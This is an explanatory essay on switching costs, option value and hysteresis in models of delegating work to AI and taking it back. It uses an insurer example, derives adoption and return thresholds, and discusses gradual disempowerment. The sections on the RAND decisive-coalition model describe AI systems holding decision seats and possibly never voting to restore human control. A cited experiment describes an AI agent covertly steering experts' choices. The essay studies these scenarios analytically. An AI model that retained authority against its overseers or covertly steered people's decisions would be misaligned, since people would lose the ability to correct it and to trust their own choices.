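# Reversing delegation to AI: switching costs and option value in formal models

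## What it means to delegate work to AI and to take it back

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that people previously carried out. A return means that people take the task or decision back. Much of the writing on the long-run effects of AI is about delegation, with little on returns. Some authors argue that returns will become impossible in practice, while others build models in which people never take a task back. Economists have long studied business decisions that a firm must pay to undo, and their tools fit AI delegation fairly well.

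Suppose an insurer's claims adjusters read each file, check it against the policy, look for signs of fraud and decide what to pay. The insurer then gives these decisions to an AI system, which approves or refuses most claims by itself. Three years later, complaints have risen and the board is considering whether to give the decisions back to staff. But most of the adjusters have left, the software they used no longer runs, and nobody has trained a new adjuster since the change.

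Real insurers have already delegated some claims work to AI. Lemonade, a listed American insurer, tells its investors that 96% of claims start with an AI system and 55% are resolved without a human, according to *When the AI works, customers love it* (2026), a brief from the analytics vendor Dimension Labs that reports the figures second-hand. If they are right, 45% of claims still involve a person at some point, so the company has staff who could help it take the work back. Other claims leaders would delegate less. They want to hand tasks to AI but keep the decisions, as Davis reported in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (2026).

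### Switching costs, option value and hysteresis

Delegating the decisions to AI has a one-off cost, K, on top of the insurer's annual spending on salaries or usage fees. K covers adapting the AI system to the insurer's policies, connecting it to the insurer's records, testing it, and paying severance to the adjusters who go. Returning the decisions to adjusters also has a one-off cost, R, which covers recruiting and training them, rebuilding the software they need, and dealing with the claims that pile up in the meantime. Both are switching costs, meaning one-off costs of changing how an organisation does a task, and R is the reversal cost.

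A sunk cost is money or effort that the insurer cannot recover if it undoes the decision. Severance pay is entirely sunk. Servers are only partly sunk, because the insurer can resell them. Boards easily confuse sunk costs with reversal costs. A director who objects that the company has already spent too much on the AI system to abandon it is pointing at K, which is gone whatever the board decides and gives no reason to stay. A director who objects that rehiring would cost too much is pointing at R, which the company has yet to pay, and that is a perfectly good reason. (K does come back into the sum if the insurer might want to delegate again later, since it would have to pay some of it a second time.)

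Suppose the board is unsure how the AI system will perform in a year of bad storms. If it waits a year before delegating, it will know more, and the value of being able to decide later with that knowledge is an option value. The same reasoning applies after delegation. The supplier may fix the fault behind the complaints, in which case an insurer that had rushed to take the decisions back would have paid R for nothing. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, used this idea to explain why firms delay investing until the price is well above long-run average cost and why they stay in business through long periods of operating losses, both of which look odd under standard investment theory. Dixit concluded that under uncertainty "a great deal of inertia is optimal". An insurer that keeps a disappointing AI system may therefore be acting sensibly, so its inaction is only weak evidence that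 it cannot take the decisions back.

Switching costs also produce hysteresis, a change that persists after its cause has gone. Suppose the insurer delegated because the AI system cut the cost of handling a claim by a third, and the supplier then raises its prices until the saving disappears. An insurer that still had its adjusters would not delegate at the new price, but this insurer will not return the decisions to people either, because it would pay R and save nothing. Two firms facing identical prices can therefore differ in whether AI or people handle their claims, because one of them delegated when AI was cheaper. A firm delegates a task when the advantage of AI rises above an adoption threshold, and gives the task back to people only when that advantage falls below a lower return threshold.

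### Four changes that pass for reversal

"Taking back control" from AI can mean replacing one AI supplier with another, returning a task to people, returning decision-making authority to them, or restoring human influence across a society. These have different costs, and evidence that one is easy may be irrelevant to the others.

The US Department of Defense is a clear example of a customer changing AI supplier. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the department tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems after Anthropic refused to drop its guardrails on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic. This moves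 work from one AI system to another and returns none of it to people. An insurer that does the same incurs a switching cost, but we can infer little about R from its size. Being able to change supplier easily may even make a return less likely, since a firm that quarrels with one supplier can switch to another instead of rebuilding its own staff.

Taking a task back from AI means that people do the work again. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, requires that the team be able to reassign any delegated task to a person "without friction or stigma", and that it keep a register of what it has delegated and why. The framework includes these requirements because it expects organisations under productivity pressure to keep increasing delegation without reversing it. A rule can probably deal with the stigma, but friction is harder to remove because a rule can't provide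 the adjusters that the insurer has stopped training.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "reversibility" more narrowly, to mean whether the effects of a task can be undone. Nobody can unsend an email or undo an executed trade, whereas a draft does no harm until someone sends it. Whether a firm can correct a decision is separate from whether its staff could make the next one. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim next week even if it has no adjusters left, and it may never recover a fraudulent payout even with a full staff of adjusters.

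Authority can stay with an AI system even after people take the task back. The insurer could rehire fifty adjusters and seat each of them in front of a screen that shows the system's proposed payment, its reasons, and a queue of eighty more claims. The adjusters would sign off on every payment, but the system would in effect decide most of them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) analyses such cases using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the sign-off. AI can also do much of the work while people still make the decisions, which is roughly what the claims leaders in Davis's report want. Measuring human control by counting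 human hours would overstate it in the first case and understate it in the second.

Restoring human influence across a society is a far larger change than any one insurer can make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets that test. The analysis scores influence in a given state from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability of permanent loss separately, because a low score today does not show that recovery is out of reach. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, also distinguishes disempowerment in particular situations from more permanent, structural disempowerment, and adds that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem.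 People could regain influence without taking back most tasks. For example, a legislature that regained the power to set and enforce rules for claims systems would have restored some human influence even if no adjuster went back to work.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that humans could permanently lose their influence through ordinary delegation. In what they call gradual disempowerment, society passes work and decisions to AI in many small transfers, and people lose control of society. This requires no sudden takeover, and no AI system has to scheme or seize power.

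1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human interests, roughly and with many failures.
2. People keep them that way partly through explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to function, which gives them a reason to look after people.
3. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, from paid work to companionship. Decision-makers who resist replacing people lose out to those who do not.
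4. As people drop out, both the explicit controls and the dependence on human labour weaken. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens.
5. The losses spread from one domain to another. Companies that gain from replacing people use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which undermines political attempts to protect human work and makes the companies richer still.
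6. The loss of influence becomes "effectively irreversible". Since human flourishing takes substantial resources, which people could no longer secure, the end result could be extinction or something comparable.

The first five steps describe a decline. If people could reverse it after thirty years, it would be bad but temporary. The argument's conclusion that humanity faces an existential catastrophe therefore depends on the sixth step.

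They give two main reasons for this. The first is that competition puts anyone who goes back at a disadvantage. For example, an insurer that rehires its adjusters while its rivals do not may have higher costs. The second is that the capacity for joint action decays because, according to the plain-language summary of *Position*, AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour while they stop depending on their citizens' labour. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of a corporate board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plummet, and of government officials who find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

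All of this makes a return expensive, perhaps too expensive for any single organisation to choose, but not impossible. So "effectively irreversible" is best read as a claim about the size of R compared with what anyone would gain by returning. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes something similar, a "reversibility threshold". Institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise before the threshold, but beyond it they would have to compete directly with highly capable AI systems, and rebuilding would take investments so large and sustained that no institution could rationally make them. The threshold moves with the growth of AI capability, the depth of delegation and the spread of lost skills across institutions. The paper leaves its location in any real system as a research question, so the idea clarifies the claim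 but does not yet support it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the loss of influence and leave out feedback that would slow it. Society in their account therefore declines without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička holds that organised resistance could make the path branch or reverse. The objection identifies a real gap, but the historical cases support it less than they seem to. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest against the power loom, but the looms stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. More recent union demands for protective rules in the creative industries bear more on whether employers delegate in the first place than on whether they go back. Jedlička also describes lock-in,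 the process by which sunk costs, routines and coordination effects make a choice hard to reverse, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The dispute depends on whether resistance would grow faster than the cost of going back.

AI might also reduce that cost. 80,000 Hours lists several objections, one of which is that advanced AI will help people deal with the problem. For the insurer, an AI tutor could train new adjusters in weeks, which would lower R.

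### Why a model needs a rule for return

A writer can call delegation "effectively irreversible" in prose without defining the phrase, but the builder of a formal model has to specify when delegated tasks go back to people and on what terms. If the equations contain only a term for delegation, the builder has assumed that tasks never go back, perhaps without noticing.

Whether a model ends in total replacement can depend on whether it includes people taking tasks back. If people delegate 5% of the tasks they still do each year and take none back, AI has 92% of all tasks after 50 years. At 1% a year, it has only 39% after 50 years, but 99% after 500, so a lower rate delays total replacement without preventing it. If people delegate at the 5% rate but also take back 2% of delegated tasks each year, AI's share settles at 5/7, or about 71%. That may still be uncomfortably high, and a share of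 tasks is a crude measure of influence.

The simplest rule is that people never take back a task they have delegated. Delegation is then an absorbing state, and in the long run AI does every task that people ever had reason to delegate, even briefly.

Return may instead be free, with R equal to zero. The long-run outcome then follows current conditions, and a task stays with AI only while AI does it better, give or take a margin because a firm that takes a task back may have to pay K again. Established theories of delegation tend towards this assumption. *Behavioural feasible set* observes that they share the premise that an organisation can revise its own decision boundaries. The economics of delegation and the literature on gradual disempowerment thus start from nearly opposite assumptions about return, which may partly explain why their conclusions differ.

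The remaining rule allows return at a cost R. The long-run outcome can then depend on history, because a task that moves to AI during a temporary advantage may stay there after the advantage ends, unless conditions change enough to bring it back. The other two rules are extremes of this one, with R at zero or too high for anyone to pay, so a modeller who adopts it has to justify a value for R instead of assuming an extreme. R can also change over time. If it starts low and rises with every year that the adjusters are away, a choice that the insurer could at first reverse cheaply may become too expensive to reverse.

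## Finding out why a return would not happen

A delegated task may stay with AI permanently because nobody wants it back, because people want it back but cannot justify the cost, or because the people who want it back no longer have the authority to order a return. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", which could mean any of these. A modeller has to choose between them, because each needs different equations and a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, making it cheap to retrain staff will not lead a firm to take a task back if it is content with its AI system.

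### Nobody wants to return

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever person or AI system does it at the lowest cost. This cost includes a charge for risk as well as pay or usage fees. For people the risks are errors, absence and turnover, and for AI they are unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the organisation's reputation.

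Their Corollary 5 is titled "Irreversibility of Automation". Suppose an AI system is already cheaper than a particular employee for a task, human costs and the constraints on the organisation stay fixed, the AI system's cost never rises, and switching costs are negligible. Then the task never returns to that employee in the cheapest allocation.

The organisation's total cost is a weighted average of the costs of everyone who shares the task, so giving any share to a more expensive candidate raises the total. Let h be the employee's annual cost and a(t) the AI system's cost in year t. The AI system is cheaper at the starting date t₀ and its cost never rises, so a(t) ≤ a(t₀) < h in every later year. The employee is therefore never the cheapest candidate again and never gets any of the task.

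The firm in this argument is free to go back, since R is zero, nobody has lost any skills, and the managers could rehire tomorrow. They don't because the assumptions guarantee that AI stays cheaper. The same proof would show that a firm never returns to a more expensive supplier of printer paper, provided the cheaper supplier never raises its prices. Delegation is permanent here without any lock-in, but only as long as the assumptions hold.

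Banerjee and Singh give a calibrated example that can be used to test those assumptions. In a professional services firm with 256 analysts, an analyst costs $101,500 a year, including a $7,500 charge for risk. An AI system doing the same job costs $40,950, made up of $30,000 for risk, $8,000 for running it and about $3,000 for development and capability. Each of the following changes would close the $60,550 gap if everything else stayed the same.

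| Change | Annual cost now | The analyst becomes cheaper when the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| AI running costs rise | $8,000 | above $68,550 |
| The risk charge for AI rises | $30,000 | above $90,550 |
| The analyst's total cost falls | $101,500 | below $40,950 |

For a return to happen, running costs would have to rise more than eightfold, which seems unlikely while customers can change supplier. Pay cuts would not close the gap either, since even an analyst paid no skill premium costs $77,500. An analyst who learned to do two and a half times as much work for the same pay would just about close it.

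The assumption that AI costs never rise is weakest for the risk charge, which is an estimate and makes up nearly three quarters of the AI system's cost. It requires that nobody ever finds the system more harmful than the firm first thought. The charge would have to triple before the firm would return to the analyst, but a firm could easily be that wrong about a system it has only just installed. Stricter regulation alone might not raise the charge enough. In Banerjee and Singh's scenario for healthcare or defence, the charge is $55,500 and the AI system still costs only about $66,000.

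Banerjee and Singh accept that irreversibility "is not absolute" and say it could be undone by human upskilling, greater AI risk, new regulation or switching costs that are no longer negligible. Switching costs do not belong on that list. A high K can stop a firm from delegating even when AI is cheaper, which is why the corollary requires negligible switching costs. But once the firm has delegated, a high R only gives it another reason to stay. Banerjee and Singh also describe AI adoption as path-dependent, which their model does not support. In the model, the best allocation depends only on current costs, so two firms with the same costs make the same choice whatever their histories.

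"Nobody wants to return" means nobody whose costs count in the model. Banerjee and Singh minimise the organisation's own costs and leave out political and legal responses. An insurer's customers might badly want human adjusters back, but their complaints count in such a model only to the extent that they cost the insurer money. There may be nothing to fix if AI is simply doing the job better. If there is a problem, the remedy is to change what the firm pays, for example by making it liable for claims that the AI system wrongly refuses.

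### People want to return but the cost is too high

Suppose now that serious harms do come to light, and the AI system's annual cost in the same example rises to $111,500, which is $10,000 more than the analyst's. If R were zero, the firm would return the work at once. But suppose that recruiting and training an analyst and rebuilding the old systems costs $50,000 per post. If the firm expects the supplier to fix the fault within three years, it would be spending $50,000 to save at most $30,000 (ignoring interest), so it keeps the AI system.

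A model of this situation needs three inputs that Banerjee and Singh's corollary does not: who is doing the task now, a value for R, and some expectation about how long the new conditions will last. The first is needed because of hysteresis.

The right remedy also depends on why a firm would not return. A grant of $25,000 per post would halve the firm's cost of going back, and a return would then pay for itself within three years. The same grant would not help at the original prices, where a firm that went back would receive $25,000 and then lose $60,550 every year. A policymaker who knew only that both firms had stayed with AI could not tell which one would go back if given the grant.

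R may also depend on what everyone else has done. MIT describes a formal model in which AI agents discourage people from learning for themselves. A community's general knowledge comes from individual learning and takes continuing effort to sustain, so it shrinks and can reach a tipping point. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. A firm in such a community that wanted its analysts back might find few people who had learned the work, however much it offered to pay.

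### Those who want to return cannot order it

A return can also fail to happen when the switching costs are manageable and many people want it, because those people have lost the power to decide. A model that includes only switching costs cannot represent this, so it also has to specify who decides.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of people and AI systems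 in them.

For example, a committee of five people might use majority votes to set the insurer's rules for paying claims. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. Groups of four or five are also decisive, which brings the total to 16 decisive coalitions.

AI can reduce human agency in this committee through each of the three pathways that Moon and Boudreaux identify. One of them, human disenfranchisement, takes people out of the decision. If the insurer automates the work of two of the five members and abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide. That leaves three minimal coalitions, none of which includes either of the removed members.

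AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power of their own. If AI systems take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but only one consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, none does. The minimal coalitions stay the same size throughout, so tracking size alone would miss the shift.

Under agenda control, people still cast every vote, but AI shapes the options that reach them. Suppose there are four possible rules for water-damage claims and all five members of a committee would prefer the fourth, but the AI system that prepares their papers puts forward only the first two. The members cannot adopt the rule they all want. The voting records would look normal, so the metrics can detect the problem only if someone calculates them over all four options.

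Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* provides some experimental evidence of influence close to agenda control. In the experiment, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and then made a policy recommendation. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they later justified their choices, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

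The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its leans on the earlier analytical decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations. This was persuasion rather than agenda control, because the participants saw the other option and could have chosen it. Even so, counting votes would have credited these experts with decisions that a coin flip had largely settled.

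### Whether the RAND end state is irreversible

In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee would reach this state if one seat acquired the power to settle everything. The ten minimal coalitions would be reduced to one, but the total number of decisive coalitions would still be 16, because 16 groups contain that seat, so the total alone would not reveal even a dictatorship.

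This condition does not specify who is in the coalition. If the coalition is a single human chair, a human still decides everything, though most people have no say. A five-person committee that requires unanimity also has a single minimal decisive coalition, made up of all five members. So the end state is human disempowerment only if AI systems hold the power, and showing that it is permanent requires a further argument.

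Boudreaux made that argument in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). In the end state the AI systems are in control, so they would have to decide to give power back, and they might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. Removing AI systems would also be very costly and complex once they are embedded in many decision-making structures. The points about skills and removal concern the size of R and would apply just as well to a firm whose human managers had kept all their authority. Only the point about giving power back is specific to the end state, and it is an assumption about how the AI systems would behave.

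If the coalition is decisive for all choices, including who sits on the committee, the other members cannot force a return against its wishes. The five-member committee reaches this position well before the formal end state. If it decides its own membership by majority vote, three people can vote out two AI systems, but once AI systems hold three seats, the two remaining people need at least one AI vote to win back a seat.

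Whether that makes the loss permanent depends on how likely the AI systems are to vote to restore human control, which the theory of coalitions does not specify. If the chance were 5% each year, there would be about an 8% chance that they would still be in charge after 50 years. The loss is certain to be permanent only if the modeller sets the annual chance at zero, or has it shrink fast enough over time. The modeller must also assume that nobody outside the committee can intervene. A real insurer has shareholders, regulators and courts, any of which might be able to dissolve the committee whatever its voting rules. They would offer little protection if AI systems had gained power in those bodies too, which is the possibility that worries Kulveit and colleagues, but the modeller has to include that assumption explicitly.

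Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains. Whether such a requirement makes a return possible depends on its details. Suppose AI systems hold three of the five seats on a committee, and a new rule requires every decisive coalition to include at least one person. The two people can now block further delegation by voting together, but they cannot take back what has already been delegated. To do that, people need a decisive coalition of their own, or an outside body with the power to replace the committee's members.

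### Telling the three situations apart

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people no longer have any realistic way to restore their influence. Few of these cases would meet that test. People can keep their influence without supervising every action, as long as they can in practice challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

A firm content with its AI system fails this test, because it could go back if it wanted to. A prohibitive cost R could meet the test only if it stayed prohibitive permanently and across society, and a ten-year failure to rehire would not establish that. Loss of authority comes closest to meeting it, but only if the AI systems would never give up that authority and nobody could take it from them. The analysis treats the transfer of authority, the erosion of human influence and the loss of any way back as separate steps that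 each need their own evidence.

An organisation can identify which situation it is in by asking three questions. It should ask all three even if it is happy with AI today, because it could lose the authority to return a task long before it wants to use that authority.

1. **If a return cost nothing, would the organisation choose it?** If not, the obstacle is the continuing advantage of AI, and the model needs a forecast of costs and harms more than it needs a value for R.
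2. **Would it still choose a return after paying R, given how long it expects the benefits to last?** If it would return for free but not at the actual price, the size of R is what matters, and lowering it could change the decision.
3. **Who has to approve a return, and could an AI system block it or keep it off the agenda?** If one could, the model needs a rule for how authority changes hands, and cutting R will not help until people can make the decision.

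## Calculating when a firm should automate and when it should return

An insurer that knew how its AI system would compare with its adjusters in every future year could decide by simple arithmetic. Suppose the claims team costs $10 million a year, switching in either direction costs $1 million, and the insurer discounts future money at 5% a year. A permanent saving of $50,000 a year, or 0.5% of the team's cost, is then worth $1 million today. The insurer should delegate the work if AI saves more than $50,000 a year, and return it to the adjusters if AI costs over $50,000 a year more than they do.

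Nobody can predict the future that well, and if AI's prices and performance kept changing, an insurer that followed this rule would pay the $1 million repeatedly. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about uncertainty, it should delegate only once AI would save about $1.8 million a year, and return only once AI is losing it about $1.8 million a year. These figures come from treating automation as an investment under uncertainty, a problem economists have studied since at least the early 1980s.

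### Why waiting has value

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) studies a firm that can pay a one-off cost to start an irreversible project whose value moves at random. The working-paper version (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, whereas a decision to wait can be changed next year. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

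The margin can be large. With a discount rate of 2%, no expected growth and volatility of about 14% a year, the firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. A project that breaks even is worth nothing if the firm starts it today, but the right to start it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

McDonald and Siegel also apply their analysis to scrapping a project, but they treat each decision as irreversible. A model of delegation to AI has to solve for delegating and returning together, because each decision gives the firm the option to make the other later. Avinash Dixit solved a similar two-way problem in 1989, for a firm deciding when to enter and leave a market. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) became the book-length treatment of the approach, covering decisions about equipment, staff and new products. Delegation usually involves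 both equipment and staff, since the firm buys a system and lets people go.

### Deriving the two thresholds

Let z be AI's annual advantage, which is how much better off the firm is each year with AI than with people, after pay, usage fees and the cost of errors. It is measured in units of the people's annual cost, so z = 0.2 means $2 million a year for the insurer. A negative z means people are better. Assume z follows a random walk without drift, so the best forecast of its future value is its value today. Its change over a year has a standard deviation of s, the volatility. The firm discounts at rate r.

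Let P(z) be the value of the firm's position while people do the task, and A(z) its value while AI does it. Both include the value of all future changes. People are the baseline and earn zero. In either position the firm must earn a return of r on the value it holds, made up of this year's payoff and the expected gain from movements in z:

r P(z) = ½s² P″(z)

r A(z) = z + ½s² A″(z)

The second derivatives appear because the firm can respond to news. Where a value function curves upwards, a rise in z adds more than an equal fall takes away, so random movement is worth something on average. The solutions that stay sensible when z is very high or very low are

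P(z) = B e^(Lz)

A(z) = z/r + C e^(−Lz)

where L = √(2r)/s. The term z/r is the value of keeping AI forever at today's advantage, and C e^(−Lz) is the value of the option to return, which grows as AI gets worse. P(z) consists entirely of the option to delegate later.

That leaves four unknowns: B, C, the adoption threshold z₁ and the return threshold z₀. Two conditions at each threshold determine them.

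The first condition is value matching. At a threshold the firm must be indifferent between changing and staying put, once it has counted the switching cost:

P(z₁) = A(z₁) − K

A(z₀) = P(z₀) − R

If one side were larger, the firm would have a strict preference, and the true threshold would be somewhere else.

The second condition, smooth pasting, is that the two value functions have the same slope at each threshold: P′(z₁) = A′(z₁) and A′(z₀) = P′(z₀). Suppose A(z) − K rose more steeply than P(z) at the adoption threshold. The firm could then wait a moment, delegating if z went up, for the larger gain, and holding back if z went down, for the smaller loss. Waiting would therefore be better than delegating, so the threshold would be too low. If A(z) − K rose less steeply, delegating slightly earlier would have been better.

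The algebra is easiest when both switching costs are the same, K = R = k. The thresholds are then +u and −u, and B = C. The advantage of being in the AI position is

A(z) − P(z) = z/r − 2B sinh(Lz)

where sinh, like cosh and tanh below, is a standard combination of exponentials. Smooth pasting sets the slope of this expression to zero at u, so 2B = 1/(rL cosh(Lu)). Value matching sets its height at u to k. Substituting for 2B and multiplying through by rL gives

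Lu − tanh(Lu) = rLk

This has no tidy solution, but a computer or a patient person with a calculator can solve it in seconds. When x is small, tanh(x) is close to x − x³/3, so for small costs

u ≈ (3ks²/2)^(1/3)

The discount rate has dropped out. The cube root matters most, and it has an intuitive explanation. When z is near zero, it hardly matters who does the task, so a firm loses little by waiting. If it waits until z reaches u, it loses at most u a year, and a random walk takes a time proportional to u²/s² to cover that distance. The total loss from waiting is therefore proportional to u³/s². Balancing this loss against k makes u proportional to the cube root of ks².

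### How wide the zone of no change is

This example uses r = 0.05 and s = 0.2, so AI's advantage typically changes by a fifth of the annual human cost over a year. All figures below are in units of that cost.

| Switching cost each way (k) | Threshold if z never changed | Threshold u under uncertainty | Cube-root approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.184 | 0.182 |
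| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.380 | 0.363 |

At k = 0.1, uncertainty makes the threshold about 37 times as high. Even a switching cost of 0.01, less than four days' worth of the annual cost, justifies waiting to switch until the alternative is 8.5% cheaper. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) uses approximations of this type to explain why hysteresis matters even when decisions are only slightly irreversible.

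It is also surprising that raising the cost k eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.8, only about doubles u. Cutting both costs by seven eighths would therefore still leave about half the zone, so a campaign to make returns cheaper would narrow it less than its organisers might hope.

The professional services firm in the previous section could return work from its AI system to an analyst for $50,000 per post, and the AI system had come to cost $10,000 a year more than the analyst. If delegating the work to AI again would also cost $50,000, k is about 0.49 and u is about 0.32. The firm should wait to return the work until the AI system costs about $32,000 a year more than the analyst.

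The zone also determines how long delegation lasts. An insurer that has just delegated at z = 0.18 has an even chance of reaching the return threshold within about seven years when k = 0.1 and about 32 years when k = 0.8. A driftless random walk is certain to reach that threshold eventually, so delegation is not an absorbing state in this model, though someone who observed the insurer for twenty years could easily conclude that it was.

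The table's results depend partly on the assumption of a random walk. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a 1989 working paper, covers a broad class of processes and finds that the zone tends to widen as sunk costs grow, as it does in the table. More volatility always widens the zone in a random walk, but in other processes the effect depends on where the uncertainty comes from. The paper also finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are persistent. Shocks never fade in a random walk, so a firm whose AI system has a bad year that will probably pass has even less reason to return than the table suggests. A random walk also has no upper limit, but AI cannot save more than the people cost, so z can exceed 1 only if AI does better or more work than they did.

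Real shocks may come in bursts too. In *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk*, Cha, Han and colleagues (2026) modelled a firm that faces clustered losses and chooses how much of its operations to automate, when changing that level is costly. The firm may not fully reverse automation it adopted in a crisis when conditions return to normal. This is another example of hysteresis, in a model with quite different mathematics. Their evidence is weaker than their theory for this purpose, because daily data on the S&P 500 share index show that market shocks cluster but do not include any firm's decision to automate or to go back.

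### When a return costs more than delegating

Rebuilding a team often costs more than installing a system. The driftless model still has an exact solution when K and R differ. The zone's half-width w satisfies the same equation as before, with the average of the two costs in place of k, and the zone's midpoint moves from zero to r(K − R)/2. With K fixed at 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Reversal cost (R) | Delegate when z rises above | Return when z falls below |
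|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.47 |
| No return possible | 0.64 | never |

The adoption threshold rises down the table even though the cost of delegating, K, stays the same, because a firm that looks ahead knows it may want to return and delays delegating when returning is expensive. The cost of returning, R, deters delegation almost as much as K does. If the two costs were swapped in the third row, the adoption threshold would be 0.33 instead of 0.29. A firm that ignores R will delegate too early, which gives a practical test of whether a firm is taking reversal costs into account.

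When no return is possible, the firm delays adoption only until AI's savings reach a threshold of rK + 1/L, or about 0.64 here. Once AI saves more than 64% of the human cost, the firm delegates even though it knows it can never go back. Foresight therefore protects against permanent delegation only while AI's advantage is moderate. The AI system in Banerjee and Singh's example saves about 60% of the cost of an analyst, which is already close to the threshold.

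All these figures are calculated with R constant, though R probably rises the longer people are away from the work. They also include only the firm's own gains and losses, not any value to society of keeping a return possible.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of many firms that each choose between automating and using AI to help their staff, also has separate costs for automating and for rebuilding a team. Foresight makes its firms reluctant to join a path that they would later have to reverse, but it can also encourage them to automate. A firm can reorganise only at random moments, so it may automate now because it expects other firms' automation to shrink demand before its next chance.

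### When AI is expected to improve

The calculations so far assume that AI's advantage, z, is expected to stay at its current level. If z instead drifts upwards by 0.05 a year, with k = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the thresholds move from 0.18 and −0.18 to about 0.16 and −0.21. The firm delegates a little sooner because it is less likely to regret it, and it tolerates larger losses afterwards because it expects AI to recover.

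Adding drift barely moves the thresholds, but it lowers from 100% to about 40% the chance that a firm which has just delegated ever returns. The reversal cost is modest and managers are free to go back, so this case belongs with those in which people mostly do not want to return.

This result implicitly assumes that once a firm has delegated, it gets every later improvement in AI without paying K again. That may be roughly true of a general chatbot, but it is doubtful for a claims system that a contractor spent a year fitting to the insurer's records.

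Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, drops this assumption. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments held. Readers can still check the algebra, but the numbers are illustrations chosen to show different outcomes, not estimates of real costs.

The model has two dates. At the first, the firm knows how good AI is today but not how good it will be later, and it has three choices.

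- It can deploy, which means delegating at full scale. It pays K, starts earning at once and learns from running the system.
- It can run a pilot. This costs less and earns nothing directly, but it builds up skills such as preparing data and checking outputs. The firm then decides whether to deploy at the second date.
- It can wait, spend nothing, learn nothing and decide at the second date.

A system deployed at the first date captures only a fraction ρ of the later improvement in AI. Tewari calls ρ modularity. It is high if the firm can swap in a better model without rebuilding everything around it, and low if the system is tied to one model's quirks.

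Faster progress can then delay commitment. Let c be the firm's existing capability with AI, d what it would learn by deploying now, and q the probability that a firm which waits would deploy later. A small improvement in the expected future of AI favours waiting over deploying whenever

cq > ρ(c + d)

A firm that waits gets the full improvement only if it later deploys, while a firm that deploys now is certain to get a fraction ρ of it. With Tewari's values of c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, and an even chance of deploying later, the condition holds whenever ρ is below 0.4. It cannot hold when ρ = 1, because q is at most 1. Tewari's result is therefore consistent with the random-walk model, in which deployed systems capture all later progress and upward drift leads firms to delegate sooner. Which model fits a given firm depends mainly on how well its systems can be upgraded.

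The choice can change twice as expectations rise. The table applies Tewari's formulas and published values to a firm with ρ = 0.6. AI's current quality is 1, and the last column shows how modular a system must be for immediate deployment to be the best choice.

| Expected future quality | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice | ρ needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.00 | Wait | 0.66 |
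| 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | Deploy | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.16 | Pilot | 0.73 |

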